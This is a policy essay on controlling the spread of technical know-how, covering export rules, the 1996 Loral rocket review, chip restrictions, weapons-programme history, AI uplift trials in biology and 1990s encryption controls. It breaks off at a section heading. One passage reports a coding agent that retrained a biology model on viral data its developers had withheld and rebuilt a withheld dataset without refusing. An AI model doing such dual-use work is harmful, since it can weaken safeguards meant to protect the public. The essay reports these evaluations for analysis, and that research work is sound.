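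GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) reports that the list had more than 500 data sheets in 20 sections and that no section met the two-year rule. The companion list of emerging technologies had biology sections that nobody had updated since 1999. The departments of Commerce and State told GAO that the end of the updates had not hindered their licensing. At $4 million a year, the programme could spend at most $16,000 on each data sheet every two years, and at $1.5 million about $6,000. That money had to pay for experts to assess a technology worldwide and agree on the level at which it became critical.

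More money would probably not have fixed the list, because several of its problems were inherent in listing know-how. An entry such as "semiconductor technology" covers both a school lesson and the most valuable process in the industry. To distinguish them, the entry would have to state the temperatures, tolerances or tricks that matter, and officials told GAO that a list detailed enough to be fully useful would have to be classified. Most exporters could not then read it. Some entries were also out of date by the time the department published them.

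A list of subjects also left out much of what the Bucy report had found important. According to the report, the danger of a transfer depends on how actively someone teaches the recipient and on what the recipient already knows. These are not properties of the technology, so a data sheet would not include them.

Officials who needed to know whether a technology was critical asked experts. The Defense Department's export-control office had 50 engineers and an informal network of specialists in industry and the armed forces, whom it considered more current than any reference work. A manager of the list objected that this method left no record and might give different answers to the same question. The objection is fair, but the practice suggests that judging which know-how matters also depends partly on tacit knowledge. Officials who protected weapons against tampering did use the list to identify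 sensitive parts, and counter-intelligence officers used its broad categories to sort reports of foreign spying.

### Rules that reach people and conversations

American law can control know-how without a master list. The dual-use rules cover technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a company in California explains a controlled process to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats the explanation as an export to the engineer's country, called a deemed export. Overly notes that the regulations of the early 1980s already counted conversation, training and even letting somebody look at equipment as ways of exporting technology.

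Whether a company needs a licence to share information depends on the recipient. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the example of information that a company can send freely to a Canadian in Canada, might need a licence to share with a South African in the United States, and cannot send to a Russian in Russia. American permanent residents and people granted asylum do not count as foreign for this purpose.

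The rules for weapons go further and require approval for a defence service, which includes helping a foreigner to design, make, repair or operate a military item. Help from an American can count as a defence service even if it uses only public information. The State Department thinks that giving a foreigner an encyclopaedia article needs no licence, but that an experienced engineer who produces the same article during a technical discussion of a rocket may need one. The engineer contributes the judgement that this article answers the question. The defence service rule is probably the closest that export law comes to controlling integration know-how directly. Companies that want to give such help apply for a technical assistance agreement, which sets out what their staff may discuss.

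Two exclusions limit these controls. American dual-use controls generally do not cover information that has been made public, under the published-information exclusion. The fundamental-research exclusion covers the results of basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. President Reagan adopted that principle in a 1985 directive, which said the government should classify such research if it needed protection. A university can lose the fundamental-research exclusion by accepting a sponsor's restrictions on publication or on who may take part.

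### Advice after a rocket crash

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket crashed seconds after lift-off, destroying a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers would not cover further launches until outsiders had reviewed the Chinese investigation. A Loral executive chaired the review committee, whose members included engineers from Loral and from Hughes, another American satellite maker. They met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing without a licence for the work or a government monitor present.

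The Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance unit. The committee objected that this did not explain all the data from the flight. It named two other possible faults and recommended tests, and in May Loral faxed the committee's report to China. About ten days later the Chinese engineers began testing one of those possibilities, which they had dismissed at the Beijing meeting, and it turned out to be the fault. The Americans had contributed experience in diagnosing failures, without handing over a component or a blueprint, through the kind of repeated exchange that the Bucy report ranked near the top.

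In *China*, a report for Congress, Kan (2003) describes the long dispute over the damage. A Pentagon agency concluded in 1997 that the advice had harmed national security, because the rockets and China's long-range missiles were closely related. Of 11 categories of technology the CIA compared, six were the same in rockets and missiles, four were similar and only the warhead was unique to missiles. But the CIA's review at the time found no proliferation concerns, and the admiral commanding American forces in the Pacific said that transfers of this kind had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally". Loral said the Chinese had found the fault themselves.

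China reported 28 successful launches in a row after its failures of 1992, 1995 and 1996. The timing of the tests is good evidence that the committee sped up one repair. The run of successes is weaker evidence that American help improved reliability in general, because China had also tightened its own quality control and nobody knows how many of those launches would otherwise have failed.

The penalties came years later. Lockheed Martin settled for $13 million in 2000 over its assessment of a Chinese rocket motor. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002 without admitting or denying the charges, and the Justice Department dropped its criminal investigation. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003 over 123 alleged violations. These included help after another crash in 1995, when Hughes showed Chinese engineers how to calculate the stresses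 on a rocket in flight. The Commerce Department had approved the release of Hughes's 1995 report without consulting the Pentagon. Congress moved satellite licensing from Commerce back to the State Department in 1999.

The government discovered the 1996 review because a Pentagon analyst read about it in a trade newspaper. By then Loral had sent the fax, so the government could punish the transfer but not reverse it. The settlements may have deterred later transfers, since each also committed the company to spending millions of dollars on stronger export-control compliance or oversight.

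### Americans in Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted people more directly by requiring American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at plants in China. The rule applied to the more advanced kinds of memory chip and to processors with features of 14 or 16 nanometres or smaller. It covered both supplying and servicing machines, even if the machines and all their parts were foreign. Because the rule controlled an activity, the government did not have to describe the know-how of the people doing it.

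ASML immediately told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule, and American equipment makers withdrew staff from the memory-chip maker YMTC. Executives and engineers at Chinese companies who held American passports had to consider giving up their jobs or their citizenship. A year later the department exempted most Americans working for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries, because other controls covered those companies.

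The longer-term effect is harder to establish. SMIC had already made a chip with a 7-nanometre process by the summer of 2022, before the rule existed, and it made a more complex processor for Huawei's phone in 2023. Its engineers kept whatever they had learned from American colleagues and suppliers. The rule could still deny them help with new problems, but it took effect alongside equipment restrictions, and nobody has cleanly separated the effects of the two. It worked best where Americans were hard to replace, such as suppliers' technicians who knew a particular machine. A Chinese plant could replace a general process engineer by hiring in Taiwan, South Korea or China.

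### Objections and replies

Scientists have objected to controls on know-how since the Bucy report's ideas reached universities. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) listed open literature, student exchanges and conferences among the legal channels the Soviet Union used. That same year, researchers withdrew more than 100 unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department intervened. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson then found that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the damaging leakage, and warned that restricting it would slow American science too. Courts later considered constitutional objections when the government tried to control encryption code.

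Defenders of controls can reply that the fundamental-research exclusion answers most of this, and the Bucy report partly supports them. It held that research mattered much less to a country's strength than the details of manufacturing, which companies rarely publish. The reply is less convincing in fields such as software, where the published result is often close to a working recipe.

Controls based on nationality also burden foreign researchers personally. They treat a student as a risk because of a passport, and they can require an employer to keep one member of a team out of a meeting. Violations can lead to prison, as they did for John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor. In 2008 a jury convicted him of offences that included giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from an Air Force drone project, and he was sentenced to four years.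 The usual reply to these concerns is that an institution can apply for licences and adopt a technology control plan, which limits who can enter a laboratory or open a file and keeps a record of access. Such plans let most foreign staff keep working, but they cost money and don't remove the suspicion those staff face.

The most practical objection is that controls on know-how are hard to enforce, because customs officers can't inspect conversations. The Bucy task force named two poorly controlled channels, American consultants working abroad and foreign trainees in American laboratories, and noted that the people involved might not know the law applied to them. But the ranking of the 17 mechanisms partly answers this objection. Casual remarks at trade fairs were almost impossible to police but transferred very little know-how, while effective teaching took years and required contracts, travel,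 payments and named experts, all of which investigators could trace.

Some people now propose to restrict the creation of know-how as well as its transfer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban the largest AI training runs and research into better AI algorithms. They argue that without the research ban, a limit on computing power would lose its effect as researchers learned to do more with less. They would verify the research ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Their chip controls would be easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips. The research ban would need an agreed, up-to-date description of dangerous research, which is close to what the Pentagon failed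 to produce with 500 data sheets. It would also restrict work that the fundamental-research exclusion now protects.

### When the teacher is a model

Learning from an AI model leaves no trail of contracts and travel. A user can describe a problem, try the model's answer, report what went wrong and ask again, the same cycle that made licences that included teaching so effective. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, has published an argument that some of these answers are already controlled exports. American law defines technical data by what the information is for, regardless of whether an engineer or a machine wrote it.

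Researchers at the Law Reform Institute, who make this argument, tested it with a specialist who had classified military items for the State Department. They asked models from four American developers plain questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled technical data. The researchers did not use jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), so a determined user might have obtained more.

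The test is better evidence that the answers meet the legal definition than that they give practical uplift. The researchers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, and they have not disclosed the categories. Information that meets the definition can also give little uplift if a competent engineer could have found it elsewhere.

One defence is that models learn largely from public text, so their answers fall under the published-information exclusion. Just Security's contributors accept this for answers that repeat published material, but argue that it fails when a model combines scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. They also argue that a private reply to one user is not a publication. The State Department takes a similar position on defence services, treating the expert selection of public facts as valuable. No court appears to have settled whether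 the same applies when a model selects the facts.

If the argument is right, the exporter is probably the company that hosts the model, because it decides who has access and what safeguards apply. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on intent, so the company could still be liable if a user tricks the model. Foreign employees who use a more capable internal model could also receive deemed exports. Companies can manage this with technology control plans, an established method, and logs of what staff ask.

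The law is much harder to apply to public services. For each answer, a company would have to know the user's nationality and location, classify the content, and decide whether somebody had already published it. Specialists can spend hours on one such decision. Refusing every question that touches a controlled field would shut out students and ordinary engineers, and foreign users could turn to Chinese models. Just Security's contributors therefore want the government to concentrate on the most dangerous subjects and take account of what foreign models can already do, without requiring companies to block every controlled answer.

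The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic required a licence for foreigners' access to the model as a whole, which avoided the problem of classifying individual answers. Anthropic still had to identify which users were foreigners, and could solve that problem only by switching the models off for everybody. The developer of an open-weight model could not switch off copies that people had already downloaded.

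## How far lack of know-how stops people who have the parts

Controls on know-how are based on the assumption that people who have the parts will still fail, or at least lose years, unless someone teaches them how to combine the parts. Most of the older evidence comes from weapons programmes, and it is mixed.

### Programmes that had the parts and struggled

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of nuclear programmes and the recollections of weapons designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing the weapons. They argued that if design stopped and the designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the design work, and in that limited sense the world could "uninvent" the bomb.

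An article in The Independent gave the example of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Its physicists first thought the difficulty would lie in producing the nuclear material rather than in turning it into a bomb. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering jobs that the physicists had underestimated. A later country would probably need fewer people, because it would know that the bomb works and could read what others have published.

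Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about germ weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), using archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. State programmes were slow and expensive and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Living organisms react to small differences in handling, so written procedures left out much of what mattered. She considers management as important as individual skill. Teams learn by staying together and discussing their failures openly, but secret programmes tend to keep their members apart. If she is right, the need to hide slows a programme, so inspectors can hinder one without finding it. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, likewise counts institutions that can run a large construction project among the prerequisites for a nuclear weapon, along with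 materials, specialists and money.

The usual non-state example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with plenty of money and scientifically trained members. It tried to make two biological weapons and failed with both, in one case because it had grown a harmless strain. The nerve agent it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 was impure. The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* attributes these failures to the cult's poor understanding of its materials and asserts that better technical advice would have made the weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal.

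Nobody can check that assertion. Aum also prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid, so the impurity may be due as much to haste as to lack of skill. Lack of know-how reduced the harm Aum did, but the attack still killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

### Outsiders who got further than expected

American weapons scientists tested how far outsiders could get in designing a nuclear weapon in the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory in California ran from 1964 to 1967. (The "Nth country" was whichever one might seek the bomb next.) The three physicists who took part had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. The laboratory gave them computing support and the published literature but no secrets. They could also describe an experiment they wanted to run, and weapons experts would work out the result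 and send it back. After about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible.

The experiment showed that a few able physicists could get from public knowledge to a plausible design. It did not test whether they could obtain the nuclear material, manufacture the parts or build a working device, and nobody was trying to stop them. The three physicists also got clean results for their imaginary experiments from people who knew the subject, which is close to the repeated exchange with a teacher that the Bucy report ranked highly. A real newcomer would have to build the equipment, run each test and work out whether an odd result came from the design or from a mistake.

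The result is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Wigner may have been nearly right about the work people can do on paper, and Los Alamos needed much of its staff for the rest.

Bruce Simpson, an amateur whose cruise missile parts had passed easily through New Zealand customs, set out to show that one person could build such a missile for less than US$5,000. He could buy satellite navigation and radio control ready-made, so he did not have to know how to design either. But he already knew how to build small jet engines, which were much harder to buy, and he never publicly demonstrated a finished missile reaching a target. His project is good evidence that ready-made parts could replace work that once needed a defence company, but much weaker evidence of what somebody without his skills could have done.

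### How tacit knowledge becomes portable

The amount of tacit knowledge a job requires can fall over time. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Some know-how is tacit only because nobody has written it down, and a good manual can capture it, but skills such as a steady hand have to come from practice.

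In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the quickly learned skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

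Manuals are only one way to pass on know-how. Video lets a distant teacher demonstrate a movement that is hard to describe in words. The buyer of a kit doesn't have to measure and test the contents, because the supplier has already done so, and the buyer of a ready-made autopilot doesn't need to know how to design one.

Automation reduces the expertise a person needs to run an experiment, because the machine and the people who build and support it provide the rest. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and coordinate the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and deal with some equipment failures.

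A government's options depend on which of these methods people use. An automated laboratory's operator or a company that sells kits can refuse a customer or keep a record of the request. Nobody can do either with a manual or a video once people have copied it.

### A laboratory trial with everything provided

An AI model can write a manual for a particular user and answer follow-up questions, as a remote teacher would. Researchers have tested how much this helps, mainly in biology, by giving some people access to AI models and others only the internet.

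*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, conducted for the nonprofit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on tasks that resemble the steps in producing a virus. They had an equipped laboratory, all the materials and 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

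More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the three core tasks in the time available. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) succeeded. Because everyone had the parts, the study comes close to directly testing the premise behind know-how controls.

The trial is less informative about AI, because only nine people finished. The confidence interval includes both AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters and AI multiplying it by 2.6. There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4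 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The cell-growing result also supports part of Jia and colleagues' argument. Biologists traditionally learn that skill from a mentor, yet more than half of the people who had only the internet learned it within eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The result surprised people who had studied the subject. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. The virologists' predictions were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, although with only 17 of them this may be chance. Skilled people may find it hard to see how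 much of their skill a beginner lacks, as Wigner apparently did with Los Alamos.

### Studies of written work

AI seems to help more when the task is to write something. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory procedures. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which writers had used AI.

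| Study | Participants | Models | What the study measured | AI group compared with internet group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Completing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Accuracy on written and computing tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| AISI | Non-experts | Leading models of the time | Writing a workable procedure | 4.7 times the odds |
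| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | One unreleased model | Experts' grades for attack plans | Material improvement for radiological plans only |

AISI's figure of 4.7 is a multiplier on the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one in five people succeeded with the internet alone (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a 54 percent chance of success and only 2.7 times the original chance. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes the result as almost five times more likely, which is accurate only if very few people succeeded without AI. The same article mentions internal AISI studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. AISI promised further results from this work in its report, but didn't give enough detail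 to compare it with the Active Site result, which sounds less worrying.

Amazon's study used a stricter standard than the others. Gupta and colleagues called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan with AI from the start and when they used AI to revise an existing plan. Experts rated the instructions in 19 to 69 percent of the AI-assisted work as expert level, depending on the type of weapon, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count as material. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest. The grades are still experts' guesses about whether a plan would work, since nobody could ethically carry one out.

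### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

Models now do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, including models that anyone can download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared 13 open-weight models on questions about practical work with human pathogens. All scored between 48 and 61 percent, against a reference score of 31 percent for human experts. But Reflection AI notes that several such tests do not directly measure how much a model's help improves someone's laboratory work. Nearly all the novices at Active Site failed, even though they had models that already beat most experts on tests like these.

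Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, which already contain the right technical terms and the relevant facts. A novice has to work out what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them, so the novices were missing some of what the models could offer. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

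Laboratory work also requires several stages to succeed in a row. Suppose a procedure has three stages, completed by 60, 15 and 50 percent of the people who reach them. Only 4.5 percent of those who start will finish. If AI raises the first rate to 75 percent, 5.6 percent will finish, a change that a trial of 153 people would almost certainly miss. Raising only the second rate, to 40 percent, would let 12 percent finish. A model can therefore help with most of a procedure and barely change how many people finish if it doesn't help with the hardest stage.

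Something like this may have happened at Active Site, though not only because people lacked manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. One task began with choosing which materials to combine, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that a lack of hands-on skill had stopped the rest.

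The notebooks were evidence against that reading. Many people had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had tried a combination and a method that could have worked. Their success rate was 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent that the original count implied. The people who chose correctly may have been better at laboratory work, so the 41 percent may overstate the ability of the group as a whole. But bad advice from the models was clearly part of the problem.

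How long the barrier lasts depends partly on whether beginners fail because of poor manual skill or bad advice. Manual skill improves only with practice, but a developer can correct bad advice for every user at once by releasing a better model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. The models in the Active Site trial and in Zhang and colleagues' study are now more than a year old, so both results probably understate how much current models can help a novice. The size of the difference is uncertain because the reanalysis tested newer models on old problems, not with new beginners. After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7 percent of an AI group to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030.

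Trials will always lag behind the models. Four new leading models came out while this trial was running. In reflections published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's senior authors proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether written tests are still a good guide. The author notes that this works only for releases that a developer can reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

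Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed AI's effect on participants' success at growing cells, but they had admitted only beginners. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, so the trial is weak evidence of what AI would have done for such a group.

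### When the agent does the work

Laboratory trials measure how well people act on advice, but a coding agent may do the work for them. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report a small experiment for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They used an open-weight biology model whose developers had deliberately left data on certain viruses out of its training. One of the three, an AI engineer with no background in biology, asked Anthropic's agent Claude Code to train the model further on that kind of data. This took a weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. A specialist had earlier spent several weeks on similar work.

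The test had one participant and no comparison group. She was an AI engineer, so she already had half of the relevant skills, and she could use published training code that the specialist had lacked. The altered model predicted its training data better, but its improvement on data it had not seen was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers thought the danger was low because other public models were already better at the task. Still, by their account the agent did all the hard parts, including finding the data, adapting the code and running the training.

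The result probably differs from Active Site's because every step of this job took place on a computer, where the agent could see an error and try again without relying on anyone to do the work by hand. Lack of know-how is likely to stop being a barrier to that kind of work first. Righetti and colleagues therefore want governments to put more effort into physical chokepoints, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, because an agent cannot get past them as easily by persuading people or writing code.

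They also think data could be a barrier. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost around $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. But the public collection of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost roughly $12 billion. A coding agent makes the programming cheaper but cannot supply measurements that nobody has made. If a dangerous capability needs new data of that kind, whoever holds the data can still refuse to share it. In the GovAI experiment, however, the specialist had withheld the dataset, and the agent rebuilt a similar one from a public database.

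## Controls on code: encryption and intrusion software

Someone who cannot design a cipher can still send a secret message by installing encryption software, which encodes information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States spent decades trying to control the export of such software.

Hardly anyone outside governments used strong encryption until the 1970s, and American law treated it as a munition. An exporter needed a State Department licence that named the product and the customer. The department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Diffie and Landau (2000) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the law let officials refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

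By the early 1990s, companies wanted encryption for office software, e-mail and online shopping. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested, the government kept the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption and to get American companies to show officials what they were building. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose access to foreign communications anyway.

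### The arithmetic of a 40-bit key

An encryption key is a number, and each binary digit, or bit, added to its length doubles the number of possible keys and therefore the work of trying them all. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security agreed on quick approval for products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of at most 40 bits. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

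A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, recovered the key to a test message sent through Netscape's web browser. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and found the key in eight days after searching a little more than half the possibilities. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also took eight days, using one graphics computer that cost $83,000. It tried about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, a full search would take the following times.

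| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 31 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | About 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^25 years |

Specialised hardware soon made 56-bit keys inadequate too. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Even a machine a billion times faster than the student's would need about 10^16 years to search every 128-bit key. On average, an attacker would find the key halfway through the search.

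Even weak encryption was a nuisance to the NSA. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, which is hard if the message is encrypted. Reading a thousand 40-bit messages a day would take about 7,500 computers as fast as the MIT one. The NSA presumably had much better equipment, but it still had reason to worry about how many people used encryption as well as how strong the encryption was.

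Some customers could get keys longer than 40 bits. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and American companies could usually get licences to use stronger products in their foreign offices. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering came under the looser Commerce Department rules.

The export limit also weakened the encryption available in the United States, where the law did not restrict domestic sales. Netscape sold a boxed browser there with keys of up to 128 bits, but its downloadable version had weaker encryption because foreigners could download it too. The download was much more convenient, so more Americans used the weaker version. Other companies made only an export-strength version, because they earned about half their revenue abroad and a second version would have meant extra spending on marketing, support and maintenance.

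### Controlling the place where encryption plugs in

A company might try to avoid the limit by leaving encryption out and providing a socket, an interface where foreign customers could insert someone else's strong cipher. Officials treated such a product as a munition, although it could not encrypt anything and the regulations did not mention sockets. The Commerce Department later added the idea to its own rules as the "open cryptographic interface". Its *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) confirmed that this was what the industry called "crypto-with-a-hole". Manufacturers could close the hole by, for example, using digital signatures to block any cipher they had not approved.

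The rule addressed the kind of problem that had defeated the limits on computers, which buyers evaded by connecting permitted machines to make a restricted one. A foreign customer could still get an American word processor and a strong cipher separately, but had to make them work together without a ready-made interface.

Companies went to some trouble to comply. One large vendor, whose customers assembled its main product from modules, found no sensible way to sell it under the rule, so it gave its American customers much weaker encryption. Another was reluctant to separate the encryption from the rest of its code even internally, because a skilled programmer might find the boundary and swap in something stronger. Most websites that offered Kerberos, a program for verifying users' identities, removed its encryption code and every instruction that called it. Microsoft won approval for an encryption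 interface in Windows NT 4 but shipped the product worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module, though the National Research Council expected that many would not.

The rule was harder to apply to general-purpose interfaces. By 1996 software companies were developing interfaces that accepted modules for compression, backups or almost anything else. The National Research Council doubted that officials could justify refusing a licence for such an interface merely because somebody might use it for encryption.

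The controls also covered technical assistance, which the *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* includes in its definition of controlled technology under the rules before late 1999. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) had added a restriction, similar to the defence service rule for weapons, that stopped Americans from helping foreigners develop their own encryption products. An American consultant could therefore break the law without sending any code abroad. BXA's *Export licensing* records that some companies objected to the restriction.

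In 1996 the National Research Council listed several apparently legal ways around the export controls on encryption. For example, an American company could sell the source code (the human-readable form of a program) of an unencrypted product to a friendly foreign company, which would add encryption and resell the product. The foreign company would need its own programmers, but they could learn the mathematics from published papers.

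Together, the controls on products, sockets and assistance mostly kept strong encryption from being built into popular software. They did little to hinder governments that employed their own cryptographers. The major powers already used their own ciphers that the National Research Council considered unbreakable in practice.

### What the count of foreign products left out

Critics argued that the controls only cost American companies sales, because buyers could get encryption elsewhere. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones, by March 1996. It judged the foreign products comparable in quality to the American ones.

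The National Research Council was more cautious. Earlier in the survey, when the list had just over 800 products, the company had brochures for all of them but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. Most encryption products available online only did encryption, so a user had to find one, install it and remember to use it. A government study published that January found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from a non-American manufacturer.

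Some foreign products were also weaker than their advertised key lengths suggested. A Danish product used a 56-bit cipher but had customers type the key as eight characters. A customer who typed only lower-case letters had 26^8 possible keys, or about 209 billion, a fifth as many as a 40-bit key allows. But the National Research Council found no reason to think that American stand-alone products were more secure on average.

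Foreign availability was therefore high for ciphers and low for popular software with encryption built in. American companies had an advantage in integrating encryption into such software, which they could have lost if foreign companies had learned to do the same. Several companies told the National Research Council that the controls were encouraging this by sending customers to foreign suppliers.

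### Books, disks and free speech

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an e-mail encryption program that used keys much longer than the export rules allowed. He gave it away on disks, and someone else posted it to an internet discussion group that people abroad could read. Federal prosecutors investigated him for possible export violations and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

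MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government did not try to stop the book's export. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of a later version's code and rebuilt the program, showing that anyone with a scanner and enough time could legally get around the export ban.

Officials had made the same distinction when Philip Karn, an engineer, asked whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. They allowed the book, which contained working source code, but not a disk with the same code. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type. The National Research Council explained that retyping adds work and opportunities for error, and that officials relied on many small obstacles instead of a single barrier. By the same reasoning, two copies of PGP abroad posed little threat, but 20 million might.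 This makes sense for slowing mass adoption, though one person who retypes or scans the code can supply everybody else.

The cases also raised the question of whether the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects source code as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a cipher he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code counted as speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. According to Diffie and Landau, new regulations let the government have the case declared moot before the rehearing.

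Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course. He lost in a lower court, but in April 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also accepted that the government may have an interest in regulating what the code does, and sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules. The two cases established that a government restricting source code may have to justify the restriction in court, but the Supreme Court never decided whether encryption controls were constitutional.

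### Key recovery and the retreat of 2000

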